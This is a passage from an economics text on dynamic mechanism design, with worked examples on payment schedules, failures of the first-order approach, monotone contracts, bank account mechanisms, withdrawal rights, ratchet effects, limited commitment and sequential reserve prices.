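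If a rule passes the ex post test, suitable payments keep bidders honest even if the seller publishes all reports, allocations and payments. The auctions for goods that bidders learn about through use fail this test, because a higher bid can lead to fewer later wins. They still pass the average test, because a higher bid increases discounted use when averaged over what the bidder might learn.

### Building the payments backwards

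Once a rule passes, the seller can calculate the payments by working backward from the last date. Suppose the buyer in the two-good example starts at 0.6. After the first report, the second date is an ordinary one-date sale, so the seller charges the threshold price of 0.2. The buyer expects to gain 0.18 from that sale.

At the first date, the payoff formula gives this buyer a total rent of 0.19, of which 0.1 comes from the first good and 0.09 from the second. The first good is worth 0.6 to the buyer, and the later sale is worth another 0.18, so the first payment must be 0.6 + 0.18 − 0.19 = 0.59. In general,

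payment now = value received now + expected discounted rent from the next date on − rent from now on

With more dates, the seller repeats this step until reaching the first.

The formula gives one possible payment schedule. The seller could instead collect 0.3 at signing and the other 0.29 at the second date, whether or not the buyer takes the second good. Revenue equivalence fixes the discounted total but not when the buyer pays it. But the seller could not add 0.1 to the first payment and cut the price of the second good to 0.1, because buyers with second values between 0.1 and 0.2 would then buy, which changes the allocation.

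This freedom is useful when the timing of payments matters for other reasons. For example, if buyers or employees are risk-averse, the designer can look for the cheapest schedule that provides the required total. But the total may not be fixed when some false reports are impossible. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) finds that one-sided verification of reports can leave an extra rent that the allocation rule does not determine.

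### A candidate that fails

Pavan and colleagues describe a case in which the candidate fails. A buyer's first value t is uniform between 0 and 1. The second value equals t with probability q, and otherwise it is a new draw from the same distribution. The impulse response is 1 if the value is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Suppose q = 0.8 and the seller supplies one good at the second date, at no cost.

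The virtual value is v after a new draw and 2t − 1 if the value is unchanged. For a buyer who starts at 0.4, the candidate therefore supplies the good at every second value except 0.4, so the allocation does not always increase with the second report. A buyer whose value is still 0.4 could report 0.41 and get the good. To prevent this, the seller would have to charge buyers who get the good at least 0.4 more than those who don't. But the candidate also supplies buyers whose new value is 0.1, and they would not pay 0.4 more to get it.

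Supplying a buyer who starts below 0.5 only if the second value is above the first makes the allocation rise with the second report. This removes the incentive to lie at the second date but creates one at the first. A buyer who starts at 0.4 can claim 0.3 and, if the value stays at 0.4, buy the good for 0.3. The value stays the same 80% of the time, so the lie gains 0.08 on average. The mechanism violates integral monotonicity because, between 0.3 and 0.4, the slope of the honest payoff is 0 and the slope of the liar's is 0.8, which makes the integral −0.08.

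A repair that works is to treat everyone who starts below some cutoff alike. These buyers get the good only if their second value is above the cutoff, while everyone who starts above it always gets the good. Higher reports never reduce the quantity at either date, so this rule passes even the strong test. The best cutoff is 0.46, and the seller can offer two contracts at signing:

- pay 0.468 for the good outright;
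- pay 0.029 for the right to buy it later at 0.46.

The contracts earn 0.289 on average. The candidate's calculated revenue is 0.3, an upper bound for any feasible rule because it comes from a problem with fewer constraints. The repair therefore loses less than 4% of the most any feasible rule could earn.

### How often the first-order approach fails

Failures like the one in the last example are common when values are persistent. Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in *Optimal dynamic contracting*, study a monopolist who sells a chosen quantity to the same buyer in every period. They prove that, for almost every Markov process with more than two types, the candidate violates some truth-telling constraint if the parties interact often enough. It also fails if types are persistent enough and the future matters enough. The well-known examples in which the candidate works have special features, such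 as only two types, or values that equal a fraction of the previous value plus a shock.

A case with two dates and three types shows what goes wrong. Suppose a unit is worth 4, 5 or 6 to the buyer, with initial probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The value stays the same with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1. A quantity x costs the seller x²/2, so the efficient quantity equals the value, and the discount factor is 0.9. Battaglini and Lamba's formulas give these quantities:

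| Buyer's values so far | Candidate | True optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 4, then 4 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 4, then 5 | 5.00 | 4.58 |
| 5, then 4 | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| 5, then 5 | 2.81 | 3.01 |

Buyers whose value is or has been 6 get the efficient quantity under both rules.

The candidate gives 5 units to a buyer whose value rises from 4 to 5, but only 2.81 to one whose value stays at 5. The chance of reaching 6 is the same from 4 as from 5, so the impulse response is zero for the buyer whose value rises, and the seller has no reason to distort that buyer's quantity. The impulse response is 0.875 for the buyer whose value stays at 5, because a buyer who started at 6 would probably still be at 6.

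This makes the contract for type 4 too attractive to type 6. Under the candidate, type 6 is indifferent between reporting honestly and claiming 5, and type 5 between reporting honestly and claiming 4. But type 6 gains 0.54 by claiming 4, a lie that the local constraints do not cover. The candidate also fails at the second date, because it gives a buyer who started at 5 more units if the value falls to 4 than if it stays at 5.

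In the true optimum, the seller reduces the quantity for a buyer whose value rises from 4 to 5 until type 6 no longer gains by claiming 4. The seller also gives buyers who start at 5 the same quantity whether their second value is 4 or 5. Ironing in a single sale pools types who report at the same time, but here the seller separates types 4 and 5 at the first date and pools second values only after a first value of 5. Battaglini and Lamba find that the seller in their example postpones pooling as long as possible. If the middle type is rare enough, the seller pools it with the lowest type at both dates.

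The candidate can fail without extreme persistence. With ten periods, a discount factor of about 0.9 and equally likely initial types, it already fails when values stay the same with a probability of about 0.64. Yet it works when values never change, because histories in which the value changes then have zero probability and the seller can choose quantities for them freely. When changes are rare but possible, the candidate specifies those quantities, and they make it fail.

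The problem also arises outside models with a few discrete types. Battaglini and Lamba's *Supplement to "Optimal dynamic contracting"* (2019) includes examples in which first types are uniform between 5 and 6 and second types tend to stay close to the first. The candidate quantity falls as the second type rises over part of the range, so the seller cannot implement it.

### How much simpler contracts lose

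Full solutions like the one in the table are rare because the number of constraints grows quickly. Battaglini and Lamba therefore suggest looking for the best monotone contract, meaning one in which no quantity falls when a present or past type rises. Every monotone contract passes the strong test, so the seller can maximise profit within this class without checking any other lies.

They solved a three-type, three-period model numerically with a discount factor of 0.95, varying the persistence of values and the initial probabilities. The best monotone contract never lost more than 0.06% of the optimal profit. Repeating the best one-period contract, which is also truthful, lost about 0.5% when values were very persistent and up to 11% when they were not. They also prove that, with an infinite horizon, the monotone contract's loss in average profit goes to zero as values become fully persistent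 or the parties become fully patient. The 0.06% figure comes from one small model, so it does not guarantee a small loss in cases between these limits.

### Other ways to handle the remaining constraints

An alternative is to avoid the local solution. *Screening Frontiers* derives its conditions for a single non-refundable price by comparing contracts through their demand curves. Such a price is hard to find by starting from virtual values and ignoring the other constraints, because it treats many types alike.

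Ironing also works in some dynamic settings. *Optimal Dynamic Auctions are Virtual Welfare Maximizers* (2018) studies bank account mechanisms, which summarise each buyer's history in a running balance. The best mechanism in this class maximises an ironed virtual value in every period. As in Myerson's construction, ironing preserves the average virtual value over each group of types that receive the same allocation.

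*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) extends the exact test, integral monotonicity, to people who also take actions the designer can't observe. A bidder can then lie about their type and change a hidden action to suit the lie, so the designer has to check the two together. Tian's version requires that people choose the intended actions after any report, that payoffs follow an envelope formula, and that the integral condition holds. Simpler monotonicity tests remain sufficient but not necessary.

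In applied work, researchers usually still check the constraints by computer. Battaglini and Lamba describe studies of taxation and insurance that solve the problem with local constraints and then test a sample of the other constraints at the chosen parameter values. Such a test can reveal a profitable lie but cannot prove that none exists. Even if honesty after a lie is optimal, so that only single lies need checking, a buyer with three types and ten dates has 177,144 of them, counting each history of reports separately, and a buyer with ten types has about 100 billion.

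Computing the best monotone contract as well bounds how much more the seller could gain by solving the full problem. The monotone contract's profit is achievable and the candidate's profit is an upper bound, so the gain is at most the difference between them.

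## Keeping bidders willing in every period, and sellers who cannot commit

The dynamic mechanisms so far required the buyer's consent only at signing. After that, a bond or an advance payment kept the buyer from leaving, and the seller kept every promise. These conditions fail in many sales. Consumer law may let buyers return what they bought, buyers may have no cash to put down, and sellers may change their terms once they see who is buying.

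### One buyer, two goods

Suppose a seller can supply a buyer with one good today and another next week, at no cost. The buyer's values for the two goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the buyer learns each value just before that good is sold. Selling the goods separately at Myerson's price of 0.5 earns an expected 0.25 on each, or 0.5 in total.

If the buyer only has to be willing to take part at the start, the seller can charge 0.5 today for next week's good, since 0.5 is the good's average value. Revenue rises to 0.75. A buyer who has already paid has no reason to leave next week, so the buyer is also willing to continue at every date. But half the time the second good turns out to be worth less than the buyer paid for it.

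A stricter rule forbids the seller to leave the buyer worse off in any period. *On the Competition Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2017) defines both versions formally and notes that the seller earns less under the stricter one. The seller can still charge in advance for the second good, but only out of what the buyer has just gained on the first. Suppose the first good costs 0.5 and its buyer may pay an extra m, up to that gain, to lower next week's price p according to

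(1 − p)²/2 = 1/8 + m

The left side is the buyer's average gain from being able to buy the second good at price p, and 1/8 is that gain at a price of 0.5. Each unit the buyer pays today therefore returns exactly one unit next week on average, so the buyer is indifferent about how much to pay today. A tiny bonus would make them pay as much as the rule allows.

For example, a buyer whose first value is 0.7 pays an extra 0.2, which lowers the second price to 0.194. The seller then makes 0.2 + 0.194 × 0.806 = 0.356 on the second good instead of 0.25. The lower price makes a sale more likely, and the seller collects the whole benefit. Averaged over first values, the seller earns 211/384, or 0.549, from the two goods.

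This is not quite the optimum. Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2016), in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees*, show how to find it. They prove that the seller can charge buyers their full value in every period except the last, so that all rent comes from later sales. In the example, the two sales are then linked only by c, the average gain that the seller promises the buyer from the second sale. A price of p in that sale gives c = (1 − p)²/2 and creates a surplus of (1 − p²)/2, which equals √(2c) − c.

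Let Q(t) be the chance that a buyer with first value t gets the first good. The buyer's total payoff U(t) equals the promised c, and by the envelope formula its slope is Q(t). The seller maximises the average of

tQ(t) + [√(2U(t)) − U(t)] − U(t)

which is the surplus from the first good, plus the surplus from the second, minus what the buyer keeps. (Once U exceeds 1/2, the buyer always gets the second good, and the square bracket stays at 1/2.) The solution sells the first good to values above 7/18 and sets U(0) = 1/18. In terms of prices, the first good costs 0.389, and the 1/8 in the earlier formula becomes 1/18. A buyer who skips the first good faces a price of 2/3 for the second.

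| Requirement | Scheme | Revenue | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer willing at the start, or to continue at each date | Second good sold in advance for 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| No loss in any period | Optimum | 0.571 | 0.242 |
| No loss in any period | First good at 0.5, optional extra payment | 0.549 | 0.25 |
| No loss in any period | Separate prices | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The optimum gives more buyers a gain on the first good than the simpler scheme does, and they can use that gain to pay in advance. It also leaves less rent on the second good to buyers who pay nothing extra.

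### How much linking sales can add

The same method works for any number of periods and for several bidders. The seller works backwards, calculating for each promised gain the largest surplus that the remaining sales can create. During the sales, the seller needs to track only the current promise.

Ashlagi and colleagues also give a simpler mechanism for one buyer that earns at least half of the optimum. A coin toss selects either the best separate prices or a scheme in which the buyer's chance of getting a good does not depend on their current value. In the example, this second scheme always supplies the first good. The buyer chooses a payment b, up to 0.5 or their value, whichever is lower, and gets the second good free with probability 2b. That chance is worth b on average, so the buyer is again indifferent to the choice of b. If buyers pay as much as they can, the scheme earns 0.375.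 Separate prices earn more here, reaching 88% of the optimum.

Separate prices can also earn far less than linked sales. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the first good is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on up to 1,024, and otherwise nothing. The second good follows the same pattern up to 2 to the power of 1,024, so its average value is 1,024. Any single price earns less than 2 on either good, so separate sales earn less than 4. The seller could instead charge the buyer their reported value v for the first good and give them the second one free with probability v/1,024. That chance is worth v on average, so the buyer has no reason to understate v, and revenue averages 10. Extending the pattern makes the gap arbitrarily large.

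Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that finding the best scheme without lotteries is NP-hard if the two values are correlated. Linear programming can efficiently find the best scheme with lotteries.

A seller gains from linking sales only if the rule uses enough of the buyer's past reports. Ashlagi and colleagues consider an endless series of sales with independent, identically distributed values, and a seller who uses the same rule every day. If the rule depends only on today's and yesterday's reports, and the buyer must not make a loss on any day, the seller can do no better than charge Myerson's price each time.

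### Bank accounts

In the two-good example, the seller could record the extra payment m as a balance in the buyer's name and collect it next week. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts*, generalize this idea to a class of mechanisms. In each period the seller deducts some of the balance, runs a truthful one-period sale whose terms depend on the balance, and then credits part of the buyer's gain to the account.

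Two conditions make this work. First, the amount the seller takes must equal the extra gain that the balance brings the buyer through better terms. The buyer then doesn't care how large the balance is and has no reason to distort a report to change it. Second, the amount credited must not exceed what the buyer has just gained, so the buyer never ends up with a loss.

Mirrokni and colleagues prove that some bank account mechanism is optimal when values are independent over time. If two histories leave the buyer with the same expected total payoff, the seller can continue after both in the more profitable way without making the buyer worse off. The seller therefore needs to remember only one number from the past. With several buyers, *Optimal Dynamic Auctions are Virtual Welfare Maximizers* finds that the optimal auction ranks them in each period by a combination of their values and Myerson's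 virtual values. Ironing is harder than in a single sale because one buyer's ironed value can depend on the other buyers' values.

For one buyer and one good per period, Mirrokni and colleagues give a simple mechanism that earns at least a third of the optimum. It randomises equally among three rules:

- charge Myerson's price;
- give the good away and credit its value to the balance;
- take as much as possible from the balance and lower the price to compensate.

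A version without randomisation earns at least a fifth.

All three rules use only the current distribution and the balance, so they also suit a seller who does not know what will be for sale later. Mirrokni, Paes Leme, Tang and Zuo (2020) call such mechanisms non-clairvoyant. Their bank account mechanisms guarantee a third of what a seller with full knowledge of the future could earn from one buyer, and a fifth with several buyers. No non-clairvoyant mechanism can guarantee more than half, even with one buyer and two periods. Their mechanisms also make truth-telling best within each period taken alone, and the buyer's running total never falls below zero.

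A seller who does not know the future can lose much less revenue than these bounds suggest. In the two-good example, a seller who does not expect a second good would charge 0.5 for the first and record the buyer's gain as a balance. If a second good then arrives, the seller can use that balance, and charge 0.618 to a buyer whose balance is zero. This earns 0.560, compared with 0.571 for a seller who knew about both goods from the start.

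### Withdrawal rights

A European Union law adopted in 2011 gives online shoppers the right to return goods, so they can back out after learning what a good is worth to them. The law does not give airline passengers this right. A similar right for them would rule out the non-refundable tickets and partial refunds that the airline in the earlier example used to sort travellers at booking.

Krähmer and Strausz studied withdrawal rights in 2015 for a seller with one good and a buyer who learns about its value in stages. As Ashlagi and colleagues recount, the optimal contract with these rights is static, meaning the seller does not ask about the buyer's early information. Because there is only one good, the buyer has no earlier gain from which to pay in advance.

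Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020) showed exactly when screening buyers early still raises the seller's revenue. With two initial types, the best screening contract gives the low type a lottery and sells to the high type without randomizing.

In the airline example, where a seat costs the airline 1, refund contracts earned it 0.667 per traveller. If everyone can withdraw for a full refund, the airline can still charge the single fare of 2, which earns 0.333. Business travellers pay this fare when their meeting goes ahead, but leisure travellers, who make up a third of the total and value a seat at between 1 and 2, don't buy.

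The airline can add a standby fare of 1.6, which gives a 55% chance of a seat and is charged only if the traveller gets one. A business traveller expects to gain 0.25 from the full fare and 0.2475 from standby, so chooses the full fare. Leisure travellers use the standby fare when their value exceeds 1.6, which raises average profit by 0.044 to 0.377. The withdrawal right still costs the airline more than 40% of its profit. Travellers gain 0.18 on average, which is less than the airline loses, because fewer worthwhile trips take place.

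### Limits on cash and payments

Buyers may accept the risk of a loss but lack the money to pay early. Suppose the buyer in the two-good example can pay only 0.2 in advance. The seller can charge 0.2 for the right to buy the second good at 0.37. The seller then earns 0.43 from that good, compared with 0.25 without advance payment and 0.5 with no limit on advance payment.

The problem is worse in employment, where the worker has the private information and usually cannot pay the employer. *Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu, 2026) studies an employer who can see whether a worker comes in but not the worker's cost of doing so, which is drawn independently each day. If the employer could take a large deposit and return it only after perfect attendance, the worker would come in every day for pay equal to the average cost.

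An employer who can never charge the worker can hold back earned wages instead. Suppose a day's work is worth 1.2 to the employer and costs the worker between 0 and 1, with all costs equally likely. The best wage for a single day is 0.6. Over two days, the employer can withhold the first day's 0.6 and pay 1.1 after the second day, or nothing if the worker stays away that day. The second day costs the worker at most 1, so a worker who came in on the first day always comes in on the second. The employer pays only 0.5 more for the second day, which is the worker's average cost.

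In Liu's three-day example, costs lie between 1 and 2, and a day's work is worth 2. The best scheme without lotteries lets the worker choose when to start and pays only those who then work every day to the end:

| Days worked | Total pay |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.82 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.76 |
| 3 only | 1.14 |
| Any other pattern | 0 |

The employer makes 1.01 on average. It would make 0.75 by offering the best one-day wage each day, and 1.5 if deposits were possible. Liu suggests this helps explain bonuses for unbroken streaks, such as those Uber offers drivers for consecutive trips.

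Under Liu's limit, a worker's cost may still exceed the pay in some periods. Krasikov and Lamba (2021) and Krähmer and Strausz (2025) studied the stricter requirement that pay cover the worker's cost in every period.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

A designer who wants efficiency instead of revenue can keep everyone willing at every date without deposits. In the dynamic pivot mechanism, the designer chooses the efficient allocation in each period and charges participants for the harm their presence causes the others, now and later. From any date onwards, each participant's expected payoff equals their marginal contribution, which is the total surplus with them minus the total without them. Since this is never negative, nobody gains by leaving. Each participant does best by reporting truthfully because the surplus without them does not depend on their reports.

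Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate it with two bidders and an object that only one of them can use, and only once. Suppose the first bidder's value is known to be 0.5. The second bidder will learn tomorrow whether their value is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and everyone discounts tomorrow by a factor of 0.9. Allocating the object today creates a value of 0.5. Waiting creates an expected value of 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.675, so the designer should wait.

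Either bidder alone would have taken the object today, for an expected value of 0.5, rather than tomorrow, for 0.45. Each therefore pays 0.05 today for delaying the other. If the second bidder's value is 1, they get the object tomorrow and pay 0.5, the value the first bidder loses by not getting it. If the second bidder's value is 0, the first bidder gets the object tomorrow for free. Each expects to gain 0.175 overall, which is what each adds to the surplus. However, the bidder who does not get the object ends up 0.05 worse off, so the mechanism keeps bidders willing to continue but does not rule out losses.

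Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2013) developed a revenue-maximising counterpart, the virtual-pivot mechanism, which replaces values with virtual values. It is optimal when the environment meets a separability condition. In every period, each bidder does best by participating and reporting truthfully, even if they know the others' current types.

Buyers can also stop taking part because of what they learned in earlier rounds. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) describes a seller who gives a good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high. A buyer who cannot tell whether demand is low or high will accept this once, but will never return after paying 1.5 for something worth at most 1.

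### Buyers who hide high values

All these mechanisms rely on a seller who keeps promises even when breaking them would raise revenue. Suppose instead that the seller sets each week's price only when that week comes, and that a buyer's value is the same in both weeks, uniform between 0 and 1. A seller who could commit would charge 0.5 each week and earn 0.5 in total on average.

A seller who cannot commit sets the second price based on whether the buyer accepted the first offer. Suppose buyers with values above some k of at least 0.5 accept the first offer. Next week the seller charges them k and the others k/2. A buyer with a value of exactly k gains nothing next week after accepting and k/2 after refusing, so this buyer accepts only if the first price is k/2 or less.

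The seller's best choice is k = 0.6. The first price is 0.3, and the second is 0.6 for those who bought and 0.3 for those who did not. Revenue falls to 0.45. Buyers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 turn down the first price, even though it is below their value, because accepting it would make the seller raise the second.

This is the ratchet effect, which also arises at work when employees hide their ability because a good performance raises the next target. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) traces the first models to Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole in 1985 and to Laffont and Tirole soon after. Gerardi and Maestri later found that, with an infinite horizon and very patient parties, workers reveal nothing unless high-cost workers are rare.

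### Choosing what the seller learns

The ordinary revelation principle fails here because the seller learns the buyer's type from a direct mechanism and will exploit it in the next period. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that when contracts about the future are unenforceable, the best auction can require at least three rounds of messages in the first period alone.

Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restored a version of the revelation principle for a seller who can commit to this period's rules but not to the next period's. Each buyer reports their type to the mechanism, which keeps the report secret. The mechanism announces only a belief about that buyer, which is a probability for each type, and chooses the outcome based on that belief. Any equilibrium that the seller could reach with more complicated mechanisms can also be reached with mechanisms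 of this kind, with buyers taking part and reporting honestly.

Besides truth-telling and participation, the seller now faces two constraints. The announced beliefs must be correct, so on average they must equal the seller's original belief. Whatever the seller does next must also be optimal given the announced belief.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise, and the value is the same in both weeks. With commitment, the seller would charge 2 each week and earn 3.2 on average. Without commitment, if the mechanism revealed the buyer's type, the seller would charge a low type a price of 1 in the second week. A high type could then gain 1 by posing as a low type, so the first-week price could be at most 1, and average revenue would be 2.6.

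The seller does better with a mechanism that reveals less. When a buyer reports 2, with probability 3/4 the mechanism announces "certainly high" and sells the good for 2. In all other cases, including every report of 1, it announces "even odds" and sells nothing. The 60% of buyers who get the first announcement are all high types, and the other 40% are half high and half low, so both announcements are correct.

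After "even odds", prices of 1 and 2 both yield 1 on average, so the seller is willing to charge 2, and a high type would then gain nothing by lying. Revenue is 1.2 in the first week and 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 in the second, for a total of 2.8, which is higher because the seller has arranged to learn less about the buyer.

Doval and Skreta apply their result to a durable good that a seller can offer to one buyer in two periods. Skreta showed in 2006 that posted prices were best within a class of mechanisms in which the seller observes the buyer's message. In the larger class that Doval and Skreta consider, the seller can earn more by rationing the good than by posting any prices. Their principle also covers values that change over time as a Markov process, but only for a single buyer.

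### Reserve prices when the seller will try again

Myerson's reserve also requires the seller to commit to keeping the object if no bid meets the reserve, even if some bidder would have bought it at a lower price. If the object goes unsold, the seller will want to offer it again at a lower reserve, and bidders who expect this will hold back from bidding in the first auction.

McAfee and Vincent (1997), in *Sequentially Optimal Auctions*, analyse a seller who keeps holding auctions until the object sells. With uniform values, the reserve falls by the same proportion each time. In the running example, with two bidders and values between 0 and 100, the seller holds a series of second-price auctions, and everyone discounts each further round by a factor δ. If g is the ratio of each reserve to the one before, working through their model gives

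δg³ − 2g + 1 = 0

With δ = 0.9, g is 0.595, and the reserves are 34.1, 20.3, 12.1 and so on. Only bidders with values above 59.5 bid in the first round. A bidder with a value of 50 waits, even though the reserve is 34.1, because the chance of a lower price later is worth the delay.

| Seller | First reserve | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Can commit to a single auction | 50 | 41.7 |
| Tries again, δ = 0.9 | 34.1 | 35.1 |
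| Tries again, δ = 0.99 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| Sets no reserve | 0 | 33.3 |

The reserve adds 8.3 to revenue if the seller can commit. Without commitment, it adds 1.7 when δ is 0.9 and almost nothing when the next auction follows quickly. McAfee and Vincent suggest that this is one reason some sellers do not set reserves. Recruiting a third bidder like the other two would add 16.7 and would not require the seller to commit to anything.

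With a single buyer, the loss is larger because no competing bidder keeps the price up. In the same model, the seller then earns 12.0 when δ is 0.9 and 4.5 when δ is 0.99, compared with 25 under commitment. Ronald Coase conjectured that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose nearly all its profit in this way if it could change its price quickly enough.

### Commitment through many customers

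A seller who deals with many people has more to lose by breaking a promise to one of them. In a model by Ekmekci and colleagues, an employer hires many workers, some of whom have low costs that only they know about. The employer can commit only for the current period, but everyone sees when it breaks a promise. After that, no more workers reveal that their costs are low.

The employer therefore arranges for low-cost workers to come forward gradually, a few in each period, so that there is always more information to lose. Workers who come forward get a spell of demanding, well-paid work, after which the employer pays them only their costs. The employer would prefer to pay the whole reward at once, while the current contract still binds it, but high-cost workers would then claim to have low costs, take the money and leave. It therefore has to spread the reward over several periods.

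If the parties are patient enough, either every low-cost worker eventually comes forward or none does. They come forward when the employer gains more from the remaining information than it loses by paying the rewards it still owes and distorting output to do so.

Ausubel and Deneckere found in 1989 that reputation can also protect the price of a durable good. A patient seller facing many buyers can earn nearly the full monopoly profit by lowering the price very slowly. Buyers accept the high prices because they expect the slow decline to continue, and the seller keeps the decline slow because a sudden cut would make buyers expect low prices from then on.
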